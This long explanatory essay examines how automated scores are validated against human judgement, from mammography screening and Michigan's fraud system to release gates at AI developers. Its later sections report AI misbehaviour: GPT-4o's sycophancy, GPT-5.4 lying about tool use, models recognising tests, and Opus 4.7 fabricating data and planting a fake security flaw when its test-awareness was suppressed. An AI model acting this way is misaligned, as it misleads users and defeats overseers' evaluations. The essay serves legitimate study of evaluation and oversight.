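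The Swedish MASAI trial had a better result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the system also helped them detect suspicious areas.

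| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The main question was whether the AI would miss more cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20% in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI passed, though the upper end of the range was close to the limit. Sensitivity was higher with the AI, and the difference was statistically significant.

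These figures measure the combined result of people and software, so they don't show how much each part of the arrangement contributed. Most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work. The trial is therefore strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but weaker evidence that showing radiologists a score improves their reading.

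Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even when interval cancers barely fall. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The AI group also had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, which gives a sensitivity of 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced before the next screening round.

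Finding the extra cancers early may save lives, or some of them might never have caused harm. The European panel favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began. But sensitivity would have risen by the same amount if all the extra cancers had been harmless, so the rise doesn't show which explanation is right.

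Radiologists in the trial overruled many high scores. In an interim analysis that Springer Medicine summarises, they called back 189 of the 490 women whose images were in the top 1% for risk, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. Calling back the other 301 would have meant many more examinations, and it is unknown how many extra cancers they would have found.

### Following wrong scores and ignoring right ones

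People who work with a score can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool even when other available information shows it is wrong. A reviewer might reject a sound change because the tool flagged it, or approve a defective one because it didn't. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is usually right.

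De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) note in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that researchers have mostly found automation bias (relying too much on a tool) in diagnostic tasks such as monitoring cockpit instruments, where somebody could in principle know the right answer. Researchers have mostly found algorithm aversion (reluctance to rely on a tool) in forecasting, where every method makes visible mistakes. People rely on a tool more when they are short of time or the task is complex, and they are less inclined to reject it when they have some control over its output.

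De-Arteaga and colleagues studied what happened when a real score went wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children in each report. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or more, the system marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wanted to close it needed a supervisor's approval.

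Because of a technical fault, the system sometimes read a family's records as zeros and displayed the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% when the true score was higher and about 30% otherwise. They seem to have been right to do so, because more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in the same band.

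These workers did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but went from investigating 58% of the highest-risk cases to 71%.

This is good evidence that trained people can correct a faulty score during real work. But they still investigated more than half of the wrongly marked cases, and the study can't show how many of those they would have investigated anyway. A score also counted as wrong if it differed from the recalculated score, which is only a prediction.

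The workers also had favourable conditions. They heard the details of each call, could look up the original records that the faulty system had misread, and had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, and they wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. The same question applies to a software team that trains new engineers on pre-scored changes.

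A team can measure both tendencies on test items with known labels by assigning the displayed scores at random. Suppose reviewers catch 75% of planted defects when they see no score, 85% when they see a high score and 60% when they see a low one. With a tool of sensitivity s, they would catch

0.85 × s + 0.60 × (1 − s)

of the defects. For a tool with 80% sensitivity this is 80%, an improvement of 5 points. The break-even point is a sensitivity of 60%, and any tool below that would make these reviewers worse than they were alone. If they ignored scores altogether, all three rates would be 75%.

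This calculation assumes that the cases the real tool misses are no harder for reviewers than the cases it catches. If reviewers tend to miss the same cases as the tool, the result would change. Random scores are also wrong more often than a good tool's scores, and reviewers who notice this may stop trusting them. A short test with a few wrong scores is more realistic than a long one with many.

Ignoring a score isn't always a mistake. The Dane County judges rejected about a quarter of the recommendations they saw. This could reflect an aversion to algorithms, but if the score ranked people as poorly as Griffin and colleagues suspect, rejecting its recommendations did little harm.

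### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, that both flagged suspected fraud and ruled on it without a human decision. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

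A state review of some of those cases found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. This rate applies to cases the computer had decided (Associated Press, 2017), and the agency's director, Dale (2023), repeated it in an official letter. In a later review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported that it had overturned 6,872 of the 14,454 findings examined by then, or 47.5%. The two figures come from separate reviews, so they shouldn't be averaged or treated as estimates of the same rate.

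The agency traced 72% of the reversals in the second review to one bad calculation. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Averaging gives her about $460 for each of the 13 weeks, so she appears to have worked while claiming. Anyone with her weekly pay records could have seen the mistake.

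But a reversal doesn't prove that the person was innocent. The agency overturned these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers were slow to do so. The 47.5% is therefore the share of findings in which the agency had punished people on evidence that didn't hold up. The share of findings that were false may be lower.

The agency stopped deciding cases automatically in August 2015 and left the decisions to trained staff. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). But human review helps only if the reviewer has other evidence to check the result against. Staff who saw only the averaged wages would probably have confirmed many of the same false findings. In Allegheny County, workers could consult the records as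 well as the score.

### When the person and the score disagree

When a score and a person disagree, a simple argument favours following whichever is more accurate on average. Suppose the score is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions and the person is right on 80. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the score must be right in 10 more disagreements than the person, however much their errors overlap. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 26 decisions, and the score is right on 18 of those. If the person overrules the score in every disagreement, only 80 of the final decisions are right.

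In decades of research, statistical models have outperformed experts at many kinds of prediction. People also aren't reliably good at deciding when to overrule a model. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that Dane County judges were choosing the right recommendations to override.

Taking a second look at disagreements can help because they narrow down where the errors are. In the same example, the person and the score agree on 74 items and are both right on 72 of them. If a second look settles 22 of the 26 disagreements correctly, the total correct rises to 94, better than either alone. The second look has to settle more than 18 correctly to beat following the score, and it can't fix the two items where both were wrong.

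The person making the decision may also have information that the score leaves out. Dane County judges read a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the arrested person's job and family, none of which went into the score. A technical fault can make a usually accurate score wrong about a particular group of cases, as it did in Allegheny County.

Breast screening already has some checks on human judgement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that German screening uses two independent radiologists, with a consensus meeting or an arbitrator when needed.

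When the score and the person disagree, a second review is the better rule if errors are serious and the second reviewer has time and access to the original evidence. It fails if the second reviewer just sides with a colleague, so the reviewer should not know which verdict came from the software. Following the score makes more sense for large numbers of similar, low-stakes decisions where the person has no extra information.

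The simple argument also counts both kinds of error equally. When Dane County judges decided without the score, they disagreed with its recommendation in 284 cases. The recommendation was harsher in 195 of those, so deferring to it would mostly have meant more cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the types of case in which judges should follow the recommendation and found only those with a violence flag and fairly high scores for both other risks. By following it in those cases, they could guarantee an improvement of only 0.4 percentage points across all cases.

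## Validating scores that gate AI releases

AI developers also have to weigh automated scores against human judgement when they decide whether to release a model, and each decision affects everyone who uses that model. A release gate is a rule or review that can delay, restrict or stop a release based on a score. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such reviews, and people make the final decision at both companies.

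### Who sees the scores and what they can stop

At OpenAI, test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI (2025), the group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, judges how much risk remains and advises senior leadership on whether to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, senior leaders can accept or reject this advice. A board committee oversees major releases and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay one until the company has resolved the safety concerns.

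The framework has two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company applied this rule in August 2026. Based on internal tests and expert opinion, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had a critical ability to carry out cyberattacks. It then required its strictest security for all work on Astra, and many jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of one type after an unreleased model reached external systems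 during internal cyber tests.

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report of test results, with each major model. It also publishes Risk Reports on all its models and safeguards together, and planned to issue them every three to six months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 explains that, for a new model, experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the model changes the latest Risk Report's conclusions. Anthropic sometimes checks a model before its own staff use it widely. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview* describes a 24-hour period in which staff ran about a dozen quick assessments of that model before colleagues could use it as an agent on internal tools.

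A high score doesn't automatically stop a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, includes a test of how well the model can run influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models.

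Those objections are reasonable, but they would have been more convincing if written down before the test. A developer that decides afterwards which results count can always find fault with a result it dislikes. Developers should specify in advance what happens if a score passes the threshold, including what evidence would justify disregarding the score.

### A Claude model reviews the draft

In April 2026 Anthropic added an unusual check to its release of Claude Opus 4.7. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a commentary that quotes the system card at length, reports that Mythos Preview reviewed a near-final draft of the card's section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends). Mythos Preview is a stronger model that Anthropic had decided not to release generally. Anthropic also let it read relevant internal Slack discussions and asked it to compare the draft with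 them, looking for material misrepresentations or important omissions.

Mythos Preview wrote that the draft was a fair summary, but that some of the opening points were milder than the detailed sections below them. It added that the authors had worked under real time pressure and wanted more time to explain some results. They also had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. Anthropic printed the review in the card and, according to allthings.how, broadly agreed with it. The system cards for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also contain a review by Claude.

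This checks whether the report matches what Anthropic's researchers believed but, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, it doesn't check whether they were right. If all the researchers had overlooked the same fault, neither the draft nor the Slack messages would mention it.

Mowshowitz also quotes a defence by Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic. Outsiders can't read the company's Slack, and they may find it hard to trust the company's own verdict on a messy question when it has an interest in the answer. Thomas argues that it is much easier to trust that the company hasn't lied about a model's reply. That is a good argument for the method, provided the model would object to a misleading draft. Buck Shlegeris suggested testing this by making the summary unreasonable to various degrees and seeing what the reviewer does.

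A planted-defect test would give the reviewer both honest drafts and drafts from which someone has removed an important finding. Suppose it approves 95 of 100 honest drafts and 60 of 100 misleading ones. Its approval would then multiply the odds that a draft is honest by only about 1.6. If it approved just 5 of the misleading drafts, approval would multiply the odds by 19.

### From a score to a release decision

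Suppose a grader flags 20 of 10,000 test conversations as harmful (0.2%), and the developer's rule allows a release if the rate is below 0.3%. Under Kane's account of validity, the developer needs separate evidence for each of the three inferences that lead from the grader's output to the conclusion that the model is safe enough.

The first step is to infer from the grader's flags that about 20 of the conversations really are harmful. The developer can test this inference by having people label a sample, then use the labels to correct the flag rate. Anthropic's comparison of Bloom's ratings with human ratings provides this kind of evidence.

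Even perfect labels for all 10,000 test conversations wouldn't be enough to predict how the model will behave in real use, because real users may ask for different things, talk for longer or connect the model to tools that the test left out. The developer needs test prompts that resemble real use, and it can compare its prediction with what happens after release.

The developer still has to decide whether the measured rate is an acceptable risk. A rate of 0.2% means 200,000 harmful conversations in every 100 million. That might be tolerable if the harm is a rude remark, but it would be disastrous if the harm is usable instructions for a weapon. The developer has to consider how severe the harm is, how much of it other safeguards would stop, and what users would lose if the model were withheld. Testing more conversations would make the estimated rate more precise, but the developer would still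 have to make this judgement.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets a standard of high scientific and technical rigour for evaluations. It divides rigour into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A faulty grader undermines internal validity because it makes the result wrong even for the test conversations, while unrealistic prompts undermine external validity. Meeting all these standards does not settle how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, and Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework* relate each company's practices to the Code.

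### Why a gate's record can't show its sensitivity

A release gate's sensitivity is the share of bad releases it stops. A software team can estimate this for code changes because it makes thousands of them. An AI developer has much less data, because it releases only a few major models a year and few of them are known to have been bad.

If a gate has screened only one bad release and caught it, its observed sensitivity is 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. The lower limit is the sensitivity at which a result this good would occur only 2.5% of the time. With one bad release, the chance of catching it equals the sensitivity, so the limit is 2.5%. If the gate had missed that release, the interval would run from 0% to 97.5%.

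If the gate catches n bad releases out of n, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 0.025^(1/n). Anthropic's audit of altered models, in which an expert identified all three saboteurs, gives an interval of 29% to 100%. To show a sensitivity above 90%, a developer would have to catch 36 bad releases out of 36. By then its models and tests would have changed so much that the early cases would be poor evidence about the current gate. A developer therefore has to rely on testing the gate's parts, including with altered models like the 56 in AuditBench, and on studying the gate's failures closely.

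### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such failure. At the time, OpenAI checked ChatGPT updates in several ways. Offline evaluations scored each update on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers on subjects such as suicide. Experts also talked to the model in what staff called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the model.

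The April update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. Offline scores were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the updated model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with users too much. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

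OpenAI had to choose between good scores and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update because users had responded well. The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

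Nobody had asked a grader to look for sycophancy, so a more accurate grader wouldn't have prevented this. The A/B test involved real users, so unrealistic prompts weren't the main problem either. But the test measured whether people liked the answers, and people can like being flattered. OpenAI had also trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used them as one measure of success, so part of the good result may have shown only that the training worked.

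OpenAI concluded that launching the update had been a mistake. It said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to let some users volunteer for an earlier trial phase. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to include known limitations in future update announcements.

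The testers were right once, but this doesn't mean their unease should always override the scores, because one case is little evidence of how often they feel uneasy about an update that turns out fine. OpenAI could measure this by having testers record a verdict on every update before they see its scores. In the meantime, the earlier rule for weighing harm against delay favours caution. If a bad update does 20 times as much harm as a needless delay, the company should hold an update back whenever the chance that it is bad exceeds 1/21, or about 5%.

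### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI has since developed a way to forecast how a model will behave in ordinary use, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders then count the known kinds. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for real use. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the results with the forecast.

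The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4). All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts and any conversation with an attached file, so the results apply only to the rest of ChatGPT's traffic. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and forecast each one for the three later models, which gave 60 forecasts to check.

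The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and 5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its predictions and scoring method on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered its final predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore couldn't have influenced either set of predictions.

The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in flagged replies per 100,000. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

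| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. The simulation also predicted a large fall in calculator hacking, but that rate tripled too. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4.

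### How good the forecasts were

For OpenAI's headline result, Williams and colleagues tested whether the simulation could predict if a type of forbidden content would become more or less common. Among types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%). "Challenging Prompts", an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, was right in 7 of 13 (54%).

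Three of the six failures by Challenging Prompts were ties, because it found no extremist content from any of the models and so couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 out of 10. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecast. The simulation was right in all four and Challenging Prompts in two. Across all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation looks better on each count, but the gap between 92% and 54% depends on a small and favourable set of cases.

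The simulation also forecasts how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that across the GPT-5 series, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But assuming that rates don't change from one model to the next would probably also give a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over 50 times as common as others in every model.

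For 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation came closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate than GPT-5.2's rate did, but by the registered measure it was no more accurate overall. Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between the two models. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer on eight.

However, this last comparison favours the simulation. It includes only items that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that much on each of them, and nobody knows before a release which items those will be. OpenAI can fairly reply that reviewers most need to know about large changes, and that a forecast of no change can never predict one. The reasonable course is to use both forecasts and investigate when they differ widely.

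The simulation also did better than rates estimated from Challenging Prompts on six of nine types of forbidden content. The registered test gave p = 0.047, but the team had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, so it doesn't present this result as confirmation. The correction made Challenging Prompts look better, which suggests the team didn't make it to favour the simulation.

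To find the source of the errors, the team ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Users' behaviour was then identical in both, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors remained. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do next.

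Tools are the hardest part of a simulated session to make realistic. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact servers hundreds of times in one session, and giving an untested model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, then had a model judge which sessions were real and which were simulated. At first, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

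### Rare failures and public data

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, if 200,000 simulated replies contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as one in 67,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. But it would happen about ten times in 100 million conversations, which is far too many for some harms.

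Finding a new kind of misbehaviour requires even more cases, because the audit has to detect a pattern that nobody specified in advance. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI assumed that its audit would always find a new kind that appeared at least ten times among about 700,000 real replies. The audit found none, which on that assumption rules out new kinds more common than about one in 35,000 replies. The evidence for the assumption is thin. In a retrospective check, the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that was only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. OpenAI therefore still uses targeted tests and people who try to provoke rare failures.

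Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. They ran each of three models on 100,000 of its conversations. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use public data to spot large problems, but the estimates are too imprecise to decide between two similar models.

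### The same grader before and after

Graders based on GPT-5 Thinking produced both the forecasts and the "actual" rates. When the two agree, this shows that the simulation predicted the graders' results, but not that those results are correct.

Suppose 10 in every 100,000 replies after release are harmful, and a grader flags five of them along with 20 harmless ones. The measured rate is then 25 per 100,000, two and a half times the true rate, and the grader misses half the harmful replies. If the pre-release simulation is realistic, the grader also flags 25 per 100,000 there, so the forecast looks perfect despite these errors. A grader that flagged 25 in every 100,000 replies at random would make the forecast look just as accurate.

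A grader that flags a blunt style as rude, as in the earlier comparison of two models, could also produce the same false increase in measured harm before and after release. The researchers acknowledge that their measurements may be imperfect. They reused graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, and that validation has to be judged separately. Testing the whole chain would also require blinded human labels for a sample of real replies.

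### When a model recognises a test

Replayed conversations also have the advantage of looking real to the model. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores will make it look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 1%, a tenth of the true rate, even if the grader judges every transcript correctly.

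Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether different conversations were tests or real use. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For traditional evaluations, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%, usually because the format was recognisable, such as an exam-style question.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 26.8% of runs on a group of tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The rate varied widely between tests. It was 44% in one that invited the model to sabotage a safety evaluation, and zero in several others. The model never mentioned an alignment test when answering ordinary coding or mathematics benchmarks, even though it could identify nearly all of them as tests when asked.

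To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers can suppress that awareness. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7 by identifying patterns of internal activity linked to being tested and weakening them while the model ran. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* reports that the model then deceived people more often. In some transcripts it made up data or claimed to be human, and in one type of case it planted a fake security flaw after failing to find a real one. The increase was slightly larger than in earlier models, though Anthropic considered it modest overall. The company called the results "moderately concerning" because some of the model's apparent honesty might depend on test-like conditions.

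The researchers changed the model's awareness of being tested and observed the effect, which is better evidence than counting how often a model mentions tests. But interfering with a model's internal activity can disturb it in unrelated ways, as AuditBench's honesty tool did. A convincing experiment would need to show that an equally strong but unrelated change doesn't increase deception as much.

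Anthropic disclosed the finding in the card's summary and released the model. It also argued that Opus 4.7 mentioned tests more often without having become better at recognising them. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* fairly objects that the card doesn't specify how large an effect would have stopped the release. Without such a limit, calling the effect "modest" is a judgement made after seeing the result. Anthropic also reported hints of evaluation awareness in the next model, Opus 4.8, and a tendency to reason about how its answers would be graded, with modest effects on its behaviour.

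Replaying real conversations makes tests for everyday misbehaviour harder for models to recognise. It is less useful for sabotage, because few ordinary conversations give a model a chance to sabotage anything important. Developers still need staged tests for that, which models recognise most easily. Graders also often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling what that reasoning contains, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

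### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outside reviewers can question the evidence for a release without disputing the conclusion. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. It agreed that the risk was very low but doubted either that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough or that the evidence was adequate.

These positions are compatible because Anthropic's case doesn't depend on the assessment alone. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 also draws on experience with earlier models, the behaviour that training rewards and how hard it would be to produce a subtly misaligned model. Anthropic also argues that Opus 4.6 couldn't undermine the assessment, partly because the model wasn't reliable enough at complex tasks.

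Suppose those other arguments lead someone to put the chance that a model has dangerous hidden aims at 1%, and the model then passes an assessment that never raises false alarms. If the assessment would catch 90% of such models, the chance falls to 0.1%. If it would catch only half, the chance falls to 0.5%. That person could call the risk very low in both cases while thinking that the assessment had added little, because their estimate was already low before it.

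Such a case loses some of its support as models improve. Anthropic described Mythos Preview in April 2026 as its best-aligned model so far, but also as much more capable and better at working around restrictions. It is harder to argue that a model like that is too unreliable to deceive its testers, so the case has to rely more on the assessment. Anthropic responded in part by improving its assessment and its monitoring of models in use.

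In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The reason wasn't the automated audit, on which Mythos 5.1 had done better than Mythos 5, though slightly worse than Opus 5.

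## Keeping a score valid once people act on it

When people act on a score, they change the records that a team would use to check it. Suppose the tool in the running example goes live, and reviewers find and repair all 80 defects among the 575 flagged changes. The other 20 defects reach users and cause harm. The incident records now contain 575 flags and 20 harms, but none of the harms came from a flagged change. Calculated from those records, the tool's sensitivity is 0 / 20 and its precision is 0 / 575. A team that believed these figures would switch the tool off, even though it helped reviewers stop 80 of the 100 defects.

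Partial repair also lowers the tool's apparent sensitivity, though less than full repair does. If reviewers repair half of the 80 flagged defects, 40 reach users along with the 20 the tool missed, and sensitivity appears to be 40 / 60, or 67%. If they repair 90%, it appears to be 8 / 28, or 29%. Apparent sensitivity falls as reviewers repair more of the flagged defects, even though the tool hasn't changed.

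Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated this for hospital alerts in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026). When alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% and the precision by about 65%, though the tool hadn't changed. The rate of harm among unflagged patients stayed accurate, as long as the tool influenced staff only through its alerts. In the running example, the rate among unflagged changes is 20 / 9,425, or 0.21%, whether or not anyone repairs the flagged ones.

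This surviving figure allows a correction:

sensitivity = 1 − (harms among unflagged items / harms that would have occurred without the tool)

With 100 defects expected, the tool's estimated sensitivity is 1 − 20/100 = 80%. But nobody can observe the denominator once the tool is live. A team could use the defect count from before launch. If better testing has since cut the true number from 100 to 40, though, the real sensitivity is 1 − 20/40 = 50%. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate the denominator from how well the treatment works and how much more often staff now give it, which requires knowing why staff treat some patients and not others.

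### Hidden outcomes and changed outcomes

Blocking an item hides its outcome. In an example from Lakkaraju and colleagues' *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them. Labels are "selective" when earlier decisions determine which outcomes people can see. The problem is closely related to verification bias, and the same corrections work only if every item has some chance of getting a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that this condition is rarely met when people agree on the obvious cases. If a team blocks every change that scores above 0.9, it cannot calculate how many of those changes would have failed.

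Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient reviewer approves 900 of 1,000 changes and a strict one approves 800 of another 1,000. The team takes the 900 changes the lenient reviewer approved, removes the 100 that the tool scores as riskiest, and compares harm among the remaining 800 with harm among the 800 the strict reviewer approved. The comparison is fair only if the two reviewers received similar changes.

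A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. Their example is a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A flag that leads to a repair has the opposite effect, because the repair makes the predicted failure less likely.

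Accuracy after launch is therefore a poor guide to whether a score helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who lose the treatment die sooner, so the survival gap between the groups widens and the model still separates them as well as before. The paper also proves that a model whose probabilities are right both before and after launch has not changed outcomes. If 13.9% of flagged changes would have caused harm without the tool, and 13.9% still do with it, the flags have prevented no harm.

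Retraining a tool on live records can make it worse. If the records list repaired changes as sound, the next version learns that similar changes are safe and stops flagging them. Their defects then reach users, and the version after that learns to flag them again. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple mathematical example in which retraining alternates like this forever. They also prove that retraining eventually settles if outcomes react weakly enough to the model and some technical conditions hold. Even then, the settled model is only the best fit to the outcomes its own use produces, and another model might do better overall.

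### Running the score silently

A score is easiest to measure before it affects decisions. In a silent trial, the software scores live items, but the people making the decisions can't see the scores.

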